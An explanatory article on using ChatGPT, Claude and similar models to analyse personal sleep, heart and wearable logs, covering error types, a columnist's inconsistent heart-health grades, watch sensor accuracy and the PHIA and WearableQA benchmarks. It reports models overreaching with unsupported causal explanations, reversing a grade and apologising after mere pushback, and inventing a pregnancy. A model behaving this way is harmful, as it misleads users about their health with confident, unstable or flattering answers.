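# Using ChatGPT and other language models to analyse personal behavioural data: accuracy and reliability

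## How language models are used on personal logs, and the ways they can be wrong

A personal log is a dated record of one person's behaviour or state, such as hours of sleep from a watch, a mood rating typed in each evening, a list of meals, a diary, or the minutes a phone counts in each app. The practice is at least as old as Benjamin Franklin, who tracked his 13 virtues for 60 years. Researchers call it personal informatics, and enthusiasts have called it the Quantified Self since about 2007. People used to interpret their logs themselves, but many now give them to a language model, a system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that produces text in response to text and other input.

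The model's reply usually reads well, but it can be wrong in several largely unrelated ways. The model may get the arithmetic wrong. The watch may have recorded lying still as sleep. The same question may get a different answer the next day. Even if every number is right, the log may not support the model's explanation of them.

### What people hand over

*A Stage-Based Model of Personal Informatics Systems* (Li, Dey and Forlizzi, 2010) reports a survey of 68 people who tracked themselves. The most common records were bank statements (54 people), email histories (52) and phone call histories (26), all generated automatically by outside services. Fewer people kept records by hand, but these were more varied. Seventeen logged their mood, 16 kept a journal, 12 recorded their sleep and 12 recorded their food. Wearables, meaning watches, rings and bands that record movement, heart rate, sleep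 and similar signals, have since made some of this manual recording unnecessary.

*The Narrative Machine* (Shaywitz, 2026), a commentary on a Wall Street Journal article, describes people who give a language model their workout and heart-rate data together with their calendars, meeting transcripts, emails and text messages. One runner gives Claude his sleep and training data because his tracker's score on its own caused him "more stress than clarity". An engineer in India combined his calendar with his heart-rate data and asked Claude which colleague was stressing him, and Claude named a "prime suspect".

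It is hard to establish how many people use language models to analyse personal logs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reported that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, based on the company's analysis of de-identified conversations. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure at more than 300 million. Both figures cover every kind of health question, including what a lab result means and how to prepare for an appointment, and neither announcement separately counts people who have the model analyse a log. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), a Google paper, sorts health queries into general knowledge, insights from personal data, wellness advice and medical symptoms. Only the second category always involves the user's own records.

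One study gives some reason to think that log analysis was a minor part of the total, at least until recently. Chopra, Juarez and colleagues (2025), in *Engagements with Generative AI and Personal Health Informatics*, interviewed 19 committed self-trackers between February 2024 and January 2025. Nearly all were familiar with such chatbots, but only four had used generative AI for anything related to health or tracking, and two of those had wanted diet or exercise recommendations. The sample was very small, and the connected products described below did not yet exist.

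### What they ask

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) sorts the questions in eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method for comparing models. It breaks the simplest kind of question into an operation, a measure and a scope. "What's the total distance I ran last month?" is a sum (operation) of running distance (measure) over last month (scope). Lookups, averages and trends also fit this pattern, but comparisons, correlations and advice need more than these three parts. The scheme has no category for explanation, though users want explanations. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude with iOS apps*, for example, gives "Why have I been feeling tired lately?" as a sample prompt. The explanation row below uses that prompt, and the other examples come from the benchmarks.

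| Type | Example | What a good answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | "How many minutes did I sleep today?" | One entry in the record |
| Total or average | "What's the total distance I ran last month?" | Arithmetic, and a rule for missing days |
| Trend | "Is there a trend in my blood glucose data over last week?" | Values in date order, and a sense of ordinary variation |
| Comparison | "How does my sleep compare to last month?" | Two periods with similar coverage, or an outside norm |
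| Correlation | "How does my sleep duration relate to my daily steps?" | Two measures paired by day, and a choice of time lag |
| Explanation | "Why have I been feeling tired lately?" | Evidence about causes, which the log may not contain |
| Advice | "How do I improve my deep sleep?" | The record plus outside knowledge of what works |

For roughly the first five rows, a program can compute the correct answer from the record once someone has settled the definitions. The last two rows need knowledge from outside the record. *WearableQA* (2026), a benchmark of 4,084 questions on real users' wearable data, makes a similar distinction. The sensor readings alone determine the answers to about 2,700 of its questions, while about 1,400 also require clinical or physiological interpretation.

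Everyday questions leave many analytical decisions unstated. Patel and Thng (2025), in *How we are building the personal health coach*, list the steps Google's coach must take to answer "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" It must check whether recent data exist, choose a measure of "better", compare the relevant days, and set the result against the user's personal baseline (their usual range) and population figures. Each step has more than one defensible choice. For example, "after exercising" could mean the same night or the night after, and Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found that most benchmark questions about correlations don't specify the timing.

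### Three routes from the log to the model

The simplest way to give a language model a personal log is to paste it into the chat or attach it as a file. The type and length of the file affect what the model receives. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how this works in the business version, though the company warns that the details may change without notice. Text from documents goes into the context window, which is the text a model can work on at once, up to a limit of 110,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, and 128,000 of them fill about 200 pages). If a single document is longer, the first 110,000 tokens go into the context window and the rest goes only into a search index, from which the system retrieves passages that seem to match the question.

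For a long diary in date order, the model therefore has the earliest years in full and the recent ones in fragments. Search works well for "when did I first mention headaches?" but poorly for "has my mood improved?", because that answer depends on every entry, including the ones that match no search phrase. Exact numbers can also be lost when the log is an image. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that the system may not reliably extract values from tables in images, which would include a screenshot of a phone's weekly usage.

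Users can also give a language model their data through a connected app. Apple Health on iPhones and Health Connect on Android phones gather readings from other apps and devices, and a model can read them with the user's permission. OpenAI began offering this in January 2026 as ChatGPT Health. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT gets only what the source app chooses to share, so a sleep score may be absent or "calculated differently". ChatGPT may therefore work from a different score than the one a user sees in their smart ring's app. Anthropic's list of what Claude can read from Apple Health covers activity, workouts, vital signs, body measurements, sleep and nutrition. It doesn't include mood ratings, diary entries or phone use, so Claude users still have to provide those as text or files. Neither company's help page specifies whether the model receives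 every reading or a daily summary.

The third route is code execution, in which the model writes a program, a computer runs it on the data, and the model reports the result. The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT*, a guide for staff and students, describes how ChatGPT reads the first several rows of a file to learn the column names and data types, then writes and runs Python code to answer the user's question. The program can process ten thousand rows without arithmetic errors, but the model itself may have read only a few of those rows, plus whatever the program printed.

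When a language model writes a program to analyse a log, the main risk is a wrong assumption about the data rather than an arithmetic error. Suppose a watch left the cell blank on nights without data during its first year, then recorded 0 after a software update. The change isn't visible in the top rows, so a program based on them will run without an error message and return a wrong average. OpenAI tells users to review the generated code and its assumptions before relying on the result, and warns that a large or badly structured file may upload successfully but not be fully analysed.

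Some products both read data as text and run code to analyse it. ChatGPT Enterprise normally uses Python for spreadsheets but reads JSON files, a structured text format that many apps use for exports, as plain text unless the user asks for code. The same log can therefore be processed differently depending on its export format. Google's coach fetches wearable data from the user's account and writes code when a question requires it. Researchers have measured how much running code helps with wearable data, but users often cannot tell from a reply's wording whether any code ran.

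### The stage the model takes over

Li and colleagues used their survey, with follow-up interviews of 11 respondents, to divide self-tracking into five stages:

1. **Preparation:** deciding what to record and with which tool.
2. **Collection:** making the record.
3. **Integration:** combining the data and getting them into a usable form, for instance by copying paper notes into a spreadsheet.
4. **Reflection:** studying the record to learn something from it.
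5. **Action:** deciding what to do about it.

Either the user or the system can do the work at each stage. In 2010, a system that supported reflection drew a chart that the user had to interpret. A language model does the reflection itself and gives the user a conclusion. It also does much of the integration, and it contributes to the action stage when the user asks for advice. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change as a shift of interpretive work from the user to the model.

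A person looking at a chart of a bad week remembers the sick child, the late flight, and the night the watch sat on its charger. The file given to a language model contains none of this unless somebody typed it in.

Li and colleagues also found that a fault in an early stage damages every later one. One of their respondents had recorded his sleep too irregularly to get a usable graph and said that he had no successes to report, but he could at least see the gaps on the screen. A language model could have offered him an explanation anyway because, as Shaywitz observes, it can do so without evidence strong enough to justify one. Five of the 68 respondents named interpretation as an obstacle to reflection, three named missing context and three named sparse data. A language model can help a great deal with interpretation, but it cannot supply context or data that nobody recorded.

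### Five properties, on seven nights of sleep

Take a log of one week's sleep, in hours: 7.0, 6.5, missing, 8.0, 5.5, 7.0, 6.0. The user asks for the average.

**Accuracy** is how often an answer matches the correct answer computed from the same record. The six recorded nights add up to 40 hours, so their mean is 40 ÷ 6 = 6.67 hours. Counting the missing night as zero gives 40 ÷ 7 = 5.71 hours, which is 57 minutes too low unless the person stayed up all that night. This mistake is easy to make in code because Pandas, the Python library commonly used for tables, skips blank cells when it averages a column but counts zeros. The same line of code returns 6.67 if the export left the third night blank and 5.71 if the export wrote a 0.

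The damage spreads beyond the average. Fit a straight line through the six recorded nights and sleep falls by about 7 minutes a night. Put a zero on the third night and it *rises* by about 7.5 minutes a night. (Neither slope means much. The first has a standard error of about 11 minutes, so six nights cannot establish a trend in either direction.)

Even 6.67 is only the mean of the recorded nights, and the user may have wanted the mean of the whole week, which is unknown. If the person slept between 4 and 10 hours on the missing night, the weekly mean is between 6.29 and 7.14 hours. If asked how long the person slept on that third night, a model should abstain, which means saying that the answer isn't in the data instead of guessing.

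**Validity** is whether a recorded number measures what people take it to measure. Suppose a watch counts half an hour of lying still as sleep every night. If the person slept 6.17 hours a night on average, the accurate answer from the log would be 6.67. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this error, because it occurred when the watch recorded the data. Hand-kept records can also have validity problems. One of Li and colleagues' respondents noticed that his ratings of his relationship were inconsistent, and another was guessing the weight of his food.

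**Repeatability** is whether the same question about the same data gets the same answer each time. When asked twice, a model may write one program that drops the blank night and another that fills it with zero. Answers can also differ because the question is ambiguous. For a "typical" night, the model could reasonably give the mean, 6.67, or the median, 6.75, and a reply that names its method clears that up. A repeatable answer can still be inaccurate, as it would be if a model returned 5.71 ten times out of ten.

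**Calibration** is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims are right, so it can't be judged from a single answer. If a model attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred claims about people's logs, about ninety should be right. If only sixty are, the model is overconfident. Most replies express confidence in words instead of percentages. "Your sleep is clearly getting worse" is a much stronger claim than the six nights above can support, whatever happens to the person's sleep next month. A well-calibrated model can still be of little use, for example if it gives every claim 50% confidence and is right half the time.

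Zhu and colleagues use the term **epistemic overreach** for an explanation that implies more than the available data can justify, even if no stated fact is false. For example, a model might tell a user that they averaged 6.67 hours of sleep over the six recorded nights, and that they slept only 5.5 hours on the fifth because they were stressed. The mean is correct, but the log contains only seven dates and six durations, with no information about stress. The user may well have been stressed, and checking the reply against the log won't expose the problem because nothing there contradicts it. In their audit of such explanations, Zhu and colleagues found that models routinely cited stress, among other causes. To stay within the evidence, the model could report that the fifth night was the shortest and that the log doesn't show why.

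More data, such as a daily stress rating, would help less than one might hope. If the highest stress rating fell on the day of the shortest night, the model could truthfully report this. But with six nights, the two would coincide by chance one time in six even if stress had no effect on this person's sleep. OpenAI's training material for users suggests telling the model not to treat correlations as causes. That is sensible advice, but the stress explanation in the imagined reply was not based on even a correlation.

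## ChatGPT Health and ten years of Apple Watch data

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, gave ChatGPT ten years of data from his Apple Health app, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. OpenAI had just opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of people from a waiting list. Fowler asked it to grade his heart health and got grades from F to B. His column, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, has enough detail to distinguish several faults that produced those grades.

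### The grades in order

Fowler first asked for health recommendations and any red flags. ChatGPT told him to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, and congratulated him on his sleep and activity. He then asked for "simple scores for heart health and longevity", and it gave him an F.

When Fowler asked whether he really deserved failing grades, ChatGPT said no and apologised, although he had given it no new data. It called the grades "a blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data", which was a fair description but would have been more useful when it first gave him an F.

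ChatGPT offered Fowler a better score if he connected his medical records. He connected them, asked for a grade for his cardiovascular health over the last decade, and got a D, up from an F. The records may not explain the improvement, because he had also changed the question, which no longer mentioned longevity. Later he asked for the heart and longevity grade again and got a C. As he kept asking, the grade moved between F and B, so the change from F to D may be due to chance.

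Anthropic's Claude, which gained access to Apple Health data a few days after ChatGPT did, gave Fowler a C. When he repeated the question, its grades ranged from C to B-. Claude looks steadier than ChatGPT here, but Fowler doesn't report how many times he asked each model, and repeating a question more often tends to widen the range of answers.

Fowler sent ChatGPT's report to his doctor, who said that he was not an F. The doctor said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the model wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who studies AI in medicine, called the assessment "baseless". Fowler's doctor ordered a blood test to look further into his heart health, which included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude had suggested it.

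There is no agreed formula for converting Apple Watch data into a letter grade, so nobody can check these grades as they could an average. But an F and a B can't both be right for the same heart, so at least some of the grades were wrong, whatever the doctors thought.

### VO2 max estimated from ordinary walks

ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of its negative assessment on his VO2 max, the maximum amount of oxygen a person can use during exercise, usually given in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute (mL/kg/min). VO2 max was a reasonable measure to look at. *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements* (Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which it predicted heart disease and death better than high blood pressure, obesity or high cholesterol.

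A watch can't measure maximum oxygen uptake directly. *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake*, a study of the Apple Watch Series 7, describes the laboratory method, in which a person runs or cycles against rising resistance until exhausted while a machine analyses their breath. An Apple Watch instead records how the heart rate responds to outdoor walks, runs and hikes, then extrapolates using the wearer's age, sex, height and weight. A heavy bag, a hot day or a coffee can raise the heart rate, and the watch may then underestimate the wearer's fitness.

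Fowler wrote that independent researchers had found these estimates to be 13% too low on average. That figure matches the 2025 study, which compared watch estimates with treadmill tests in Dublin. The same group repeated the comparison with a newer watch and got almost the same result (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026, *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*).

| | 2025 study (several models) | 2026 study (Series 10) |
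|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 28 | 35 |
| Laboratory average, mL/kg/min | 49.35 | 51.51 |
| Watch average, mL/kg/min | 43.27 | 45.26 |
| Average shortfall, mL/kg/min | 6.07 (12% of the laboratory average) | 6.25 (12%) |
| Average size of error in either direction | 13.3% | 13.2% |
| Range covering about 95% of errors, mL/kg/min | 6.1 too high to 18.3 too low | 5.7 too high to 18.2 too low |

The 13% is the average size of the error in either direction, and the average shortfall is slightly smaller. The last row matters more to an individual user. If a watch shows a VO2 max of 40 and its wearer resembles the people in the 2025 study, the true figure is probably between 34 and 58. Adding 12% to the reading would correct the average for a large group but leave most of this uncertainty.

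The 2026 study also sorted participants into fitness bands by comparing them with reference data, a task close to what ChatGPT was doing when it put a person in a category. The watch put only 5 of the 35 people in the correct band and missed by two or more bands for 18. Errors of this size matter medically. The paper cites research linking each extra 3.5 mL/kg/min to an 11% lower risk of death, and the watch's average error was nearly twice that.

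Fowler's true fitness may have been better or worse than his watch estimated, so a treadmill test could have moved his grade in either direction. Most participants in both Dublin studies were young and fit. In the 2026 study, the watch underestimated VO2 max by an average of 7.8 mL/kg/min among the fitter people and 2.4 among the rest, although the groups were small. In the Series 7 study, the watch tended to overestimate VO2 max in people with poor fitness.

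Claude gave Fowler's VO2 max a D+. In his view it too was not critical enough of the estimate.

### Heart-rate variability

ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, which is how much the time between successive heartbeats varies. Low values can accompany stress, poor sleep or illness. Topol told Fowler that the watch's measurement is too imprecise to be the main basis for an assessment.

In *The Validity of Apple Watch Series 9 and Ultra 2* (O'Grady, Lambe and colleagues, 2024), 39 healthy adults lay still for five minutes each morning while wearing an Apple Watch and a chest strap that detects the heart's electrical signal. Across 316 comparisons, the watch's heart rate variability figure was 8.3 milliseconds too low on average, and the typical error in either direction was 29%. Conditions are less controlled in everyday use. *Remote Short Sessions of Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback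 Monitored With Wearable Technology*, which used Series 5 and 6 watches, reports that the watch calculates each value from a 60-second window, with more of the windows at night.

A language model can also misinterpret a value by comparing it with norms that don't apply. The watch reports the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats. Cardiologists use the same statistic, and O'Grady and colleagues note that values above 100 milliseconds are associated with a lower risk of death, while values below 50 may indicate compromised health. But those thresholds come from 24-hour recordings, and short resting measurements correlate poorly with 24-hour measurements. A model that compares a watch reading of 45 with the threshold of 50 is comparing two different quantities that share a name and a unit. Fowler's column doesn't reveal which norms ChatGPT used.

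### A new watch can look like a change in the heart

One way to avoid such errors is to compare people only with their own baseline. If a watch always reads 12% low, a real improvement still appears as an improvement. O'Grady and colleagues suggest that the Apple Watch may be useful for tracking relative changes in heart-rate variability, though its absolute values need caution. The comparison works only if the error stays the same, which is unlikely over ten years and several watches.

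When Fowler asked ChatGPT to chart his resting heart rate over the decade, the line swung sharply whenever he got a new watch. This suggests the devices weren't measuring in the same way. Apple told him it keeps improving the measurements. ChatGPT treated the figures as a clear health signal.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a person's true resting heart rate stays at 60 beats per minute for nine years, during which they wear three watches for three years each. The first watch always reads 58, the second 60 and the third 62. A straight line through the nine yearly averages rises by 0.6 beats a year, or almost five beats from the first year to the last, although the readings change only when the person switches watches. An ordinary statistical test would put the chance of random scatter producing a line this steep at less than one in a thousand.

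More readings from each watch would only make the same false trend look more certain. It would help to give the model the dates of each change of watch and ask it to analyse each period separately. Someone about to replace a watch could also wear both for a few weeks and measure the difference. If a jump appears in the combined record but not within any single watch's readings, the likelier cause is the device, or perhaps a new habit such as wearing the new watch to bed.

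Resting heart rate is one of the watch's more accurate measures. In the chest-strap study, the watch's average reading was within 0.1 beats per minute of the reference, though individual readings were off by an average of 3.7. But that study tested two watch models with the same generation of sensor, so its results don't establish that a 2024 watch agrees with one from 2016.

The VO2 max record is even shorter and less uniform. Lambe and colleagues report that Apple introduced the estimate in September 2017 and changed its algorithm in 2021. A grade given in January 2026 for "the last decade" could therefore use at most a little over eight years of estimates, from at least two versions of the algorithm. In their 2026 paper, the group found no independent test of whether the watch gives consistent VO2 max estimates in repeated measurements of the same person.

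This also casts some doubt on ChatGPT's first warning, about a "notable increase" in resting heart rate. Fowler doesn't report whether the increase coincided with a new watch.

### Forgotten facts and the companies' replies

ChatGPT also failed to retain Fowler's age, his gender and some of his recent vital signs across conversations. It sometimes left out recent blood tests. Better sensors would not fix these problems, because ChatGPT already had access to the information.

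A fitness grade can change considerably if the model loses track of someone's age or sex, because a score that is excellent for a woman can be middling for a man. In the 2026 study by Lambe and colleagues, women averaged 48.7 mL/kg/min in the laboratory and men 54.5, yet 16 of the 18 women ranked at or above the 80th percentile of the reference data, compared with 9 of the 17 men. If ChatGPT used Fowler's age, sex and blood tests in some conversations but not in others, his grade could have varied even if the model had applied the same rule every time. It isn't clear how much of the variation this explains.

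OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make responses more stable before a wider release. This explanation fits what Fowler saw, though the differences in weighting may have been more than slight. Anthropic replied that chatbots' outputs inherently vary. That is true, but a user who asks once sees a single grade with no sign of how much it might vary.

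Both companies also said that their products don't diagnose and can't replace a doctor. Anthropic said it had no separate version of Claude tuned for health and could offer only general context. Fowler replied that he had asked how he was doing, not whether he had heart disease. Asking how you are doing is an obvious question after uploading ten years of data, and OpenAI had promised in its January announcement to help "understand patterns over time". He argued that the models should have declined if they couldn't grade his heart. They did decline when he asked at what age he might die, but ChatGPT gave him a grade for longevity, which is a vaguer forecast of much the same thing.

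### What worked, and how far one test reaches

Fowler liked using ChatGPT to plot his watch data and to answer narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. A program can compute such answers, and a user can compare them with what they remember. Fowler did this with the heart-rate chart. ChatGPT did not flag the problem when it drew the chart, but he knew when he had bought each watch and could see that the jumps coincided with new devices. Activity totals can also shift with a new device, so answers about activity need the same check.

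ChatGPT Health gave Fowler an F even though his doctor considered him low-risk, and it gave him very different grades for the same question. One person's test is enough to show that such errors can happen, but not how often they happen, whether they tend to alarm or reassure people, or whether someone with real heart disease would get a worse grade than Fowler. Fowler didn't publish a count of each grade, so it's unclear whether the F was typical or rare.

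Single successes have the same limits. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts Fowler's experience with a story from an official at CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. The official's daughter, who had been turned down for a clinical trial, uploaded her medical records to ChatGPT Health and asked it to find her another, and the official presented the outcome as a success. The two accounts are compatible, because matching a medical history to a trial's entry rules is a different task from grading heart health from watch data, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

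### The releases of July and November 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT Health available to all users on the web and iOS "in the coming weeks". The release began more than six months later, on 23 July, for adults in the United States on the web and iOS. The test version had kept health conversations in a separate space, but more than 70% of its users' health-related conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. The new version can therefore use connected data in any conversation, and by default it asks permission first.

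Some of the changes partly address Fowler's complaints. Users can now review their listed conditions and medications, remove old entries and add missing ones. OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date and advises checking important details against the original source. It also reported that its newer models were better at explaining uncertainty and asking for missing context, and that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its benchmark of difficult health tasks. The announcement includes no figures on whether ChatGPT now gives the same assessment when it analyses the same watch record twice. OpenAI had told Fowler it was working on this inconsistency.

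On 28 September, OpenAI added a way to select any chart, metric or record and get a personalised explanation of it, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. This makes it easier to ask about a single measure, and also to ask for an explanation of a jump that a new watch caused.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* that OpenAI announced the Android connection in release notes on 19 November and began a gradual rollout to adults in the United States. ChatGPT can now read sleep, activity and workout data through Health Connect, including data from Garmin, Oura and WHOOP devices. OpenAI still says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. It also cautions that consumer trackers can misread sleep or heart data, and Topol made a similar point in January.

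Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Fowler's exercise on either release. His grades came from a model that OpenAI has since replaced more than once, and ChatGPT's chat has run on GPT-6 since October. The newer models may well be more consistent and less likely to take a VO2 max estimate at face value. But the old readings in a ten-year record are as imprecise as they were in January, and a better model still has to detect where the data switches from one watch to the next.

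KFF's *Companies expand AI health offerings even as accuracy questions remain* describes a Mount Sinai study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of medical emergencies. The study used structured clinical cases, so it didn't measure how well the product analyses a long personal log.

The day after the US release, Amanda Caswell reported a different kind of error in the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*. She had logged in the week before, so the error probably predates the release. A connected record could have contained an outdated or wrong entry, or the model could have misread a correct entry or invented the fact. ChatGPT Health had also got basic personal facts wrong for Fowler, when it failed to keep track of his age and gender. Caswell knew at once that the statement was false, but Fowler needed his doctor to tell him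 that the F was wrong.

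## Reading the numbers or writing code: two tests on wearable data

Fowler's letter grades had no correct answers to check them against, so his experiment couldn't separate bad arithmetic from bad measurements. Researchers can isolate the arithmetic by asking questions that have a computable answer, such as an average over 30 days, and marking the replies automatically. Google did this with its Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), which writes and runs its own code, and Meta did it with *WearableQA*, whose questions come from real people's records. In both tests, a model did much better when it could run code than when it worked from the numbers as text.

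### Why long averages go wrong as text

To average a column without code, a language model has to find each value, copy it, keep a running total and divide by the right count. It predicts the digits just as it predicts words, and the total goes unchecked unless the model goes over it again.

Models can make errors even in finding a value in a table. For the benchmark *MMTU* (2025), researchers hid a fact at various positions in real tables and asked models to retrieve it. Accuracy was 81% in tables with 50 rows and 5 columns, but only 43% in tables with 5 rows and 50 columns. Tables of wearable data tend to be wide. PHIA's table has about 20 columns for each day, including deep, REM and light sleep in both minutes and percentages.

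Even a small error rate makes a mistake likely in a long record. If a model copies each value correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will copy 30 values without error 74% of the time and 365 values less than 3% of the time. One misread night in a year barely changes the average, but it can alter the shortest night of the year or the number of nights under six hours.

In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) gave nine models 45 days of simulated wearable data as text. The models gave yesterday's resting heart rate correctly 98% of the time, but its 14-day mean only 88% of the time. When tested code supplied the figures, both scores rose to 100%.

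Language models answer less accurately when the records are longer. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), one open model answered 92.6% of counting and comparison questions correctly when the documents filled 32,000 tokens, but 59.6% when they filled 200,000. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that numerical answers got worse beyond 500 inputs for every type of model, although those inputs were social media posts, not sensor readings.

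Giving the model the right rows doesn't solve the problem either. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on long tables. Adding statistics computed for each question raised accuracy by up to 40 points, even when the text already contained every row needed to answer it.

Language models also have difficulty counting distinct things. They combine information from different parts of a text through a mechanism called attention, which works by weighted averaging, as Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*. A second workout on Tuesday changes a weighted average, but it shouldn't change the number of days on which someone exercised. A program can instead keep a list of dates, and Song and colleagues note that its result is exact if the code is correct and receives all the relevant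 records.

### One average, worked both ways

The PHIA team wrote an example of the text method for the question "What was my average resting heart rate in the last 30 days?" The answer lists 24 readings, from 61.72 to 70.44, adds them to get 1498.51, and divides by 24 to get 62.44, all correctly.

A model can get the average wrong in several ways. There are only 24 readings for the 30 days, presumably because the watch recorded nothing on the other six, and the question doesn't mention this. Dividing the total by 30 gives 49.95, and leaving out the last reading but still dividing by 24 gives 59.50, both of which are plausible resting heart rates.

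When using code, the model writes a line or two to calculate the mean of the resting heart rate column over the selected dates. The program does the counting and arithmetic, but the model still chooses the column, the dates and the operation.

A program can run without an error even when any of those choices is wrong. If days without a reading have no row, a program that takes the last 30 rows instead of the last 30 days will reach back more than five weeks at this rate of gaps. A program could also average the column for heart-rate variability instead of heart rate, and without the unit, 60 milliseconds looks the same as a heart rate of 60.

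A correct program may also leave out what the user most wanted to know. If the 24 readings run from oldest to newest, the last seven average 66.5 beats a minute and the 17 before them average 60.8. The 30-day average of 62.44 is accurate, but a user who asked because they had been feeling unwell would probably rather hear about the rise of almost six beats.

### How PHIA works through a question

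*Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Communications in 2026) describes PHIA, an agent built on Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The model writes a plan, sends a command to a tool, and reads the output, which goes back into its context window. It can then plan again or answer. One tool runs Python on the user's data, and the other searches the web.

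In one example, PHIA answered the question "How can I feel more awake and energetic during the day?" It first searched the web and found general advice, such as resting enough, exercising outside and listening to upbeat music. It then wrote a short program to calculate the user's average sleep, which was 446.08 minutes, and the share of nights with less than seven hours of sleep, which was 30%. PHIA converted the average to 7.4 hours, noted that this was within the recommended seven to nine, and identified the short nights as the problem to work on. It advised the user to sleep enough and to exercise.

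The arithmetic is correct, but the rest of the answer is less well supported, and most of the advice would have suited anyone who asked. PHIA couldn't check whether the user felt worse after short nights, because the record contains no energy ratings. It had exercise data, but the analysis steps shown don't include checking how much the user already exercised.

### PHIA's scores

To test the arithmetic, two specialists wrote question templates and the code that answers them. A template for an average has one slot for the measure and another for the period, so filling in the slots produces both a question and its correct answer. The team generated 4,000 questions this way. Some require a single lookup, such as finding yesterday's step count. Others require data from two tables, such as finding the percentage of light sleep on the most recent day the user ran on a treadmill. An answer counted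 as correct if it matched the code's answer to two digits of precision.

| Method | Language model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PHIA's loop of planning, code and search | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 84% |
| Code written in a single step | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 74% |
| Text only, with a prompt designed for wearable data | GPT-4 | 53.6% |
| Text only, with the record as a table | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from running code at all. With the same language model, single-step code added 52 points to the text-only score, and the loop added another 10. GPT-4 more than doubled the 22% text-only score with a better prompt, so 22% isn't a general limit on what models can do from text. The text-only version may also have had poor guidance, since one of the worked examples it received compares "a few selected nights" to find the longest night of REM sleep.

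This test used data from artificial users. Merrill and colleagues trained a neural network on the October 2023 records of 30,000 Fitbit and Pixel Watch users, then used it to generate 56 artificial users with realistic gaps in their data. They picked four at random for the evaluation. All 4,000 numerical questions concern these four, which is too few to establish how much accuracy varies from person to person.

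Open-ended questions have no answer key, so people graded the answers. In all, 19 annotators spent 650 hours on more than 6,000 responses. Twelve of them, who had experience with wearable data, rated the reasoning in answers to 172 questions without knowing which system wrote each answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, PHIA averaged 68 and single-step code averaged 52.

The annotators rated 83% of PHIA's responses at least 3 out of 5, which the paper's summary calls favourable. That 83% includes some middling answers, because the marking guide gives a 3 when PHIA mostly understood the question but its answer wasn't comprehensive.

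The raters' standards for "personalisation" were also lenient. One told the researchers, "As long as there are numerical insights, that would be a 'Yes'". The advice about energy meets that standard because it mentions two of the user's own numbers. The raters knew about wearables but weren't health experts, and the researchers didn't claim that the advice would improve anyone's health.

Annotators spent a further 480 hours rating answers about real users' data, this time from a version of PHIA that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. PHIA's advantage over single-step code was similar. This round covered only open-ended questions, so the 84% figure still comes only from the data of the four artificial users.

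### How Meta built an answer key from real records

*WearableQA* has 4,084 questions about 200 real users, each with up to 500 days of 16 daily measures, or as many as 8,000 numbers per person. The model also gets the person's age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity, blood test results where they matter, and percentiles comparing the person with other users on five measures. Every question has ten options, so random guessing would get about 10% right.

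Real records don come with correct answers, so the Meta team had to compute them. For example, to find which two measures move together most closely in one person's data, a program calculates each candidate pair's correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is near 0 when the measures don't rise and fall together. It repeats this with one measure shifted by up to three days in either direction, then picks the strongest result, which is always the same for the same data.

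A pattern in 28 days of data may be a coincidence, so the team screened the patterns it found across the cohort before turning them into questions:

- **Strength:** a correlation had to be at least 0.5 in size and have the same sign in both halves of the 28 days. In comparisons, the winning option had to beat the runner-up by at least 0.15.
- **Stability:** the program drew random samples of the days 30 times, and the same answer had to come out at least 80% of the time. It also had to survive the removal of any single day.
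- **Comparison with mismatched people:** the team paired one person's data with another's and looked for the same patterns. Any that turned up there are coincidences. The team kept a pattern only if it was at least five times as common in the real data.

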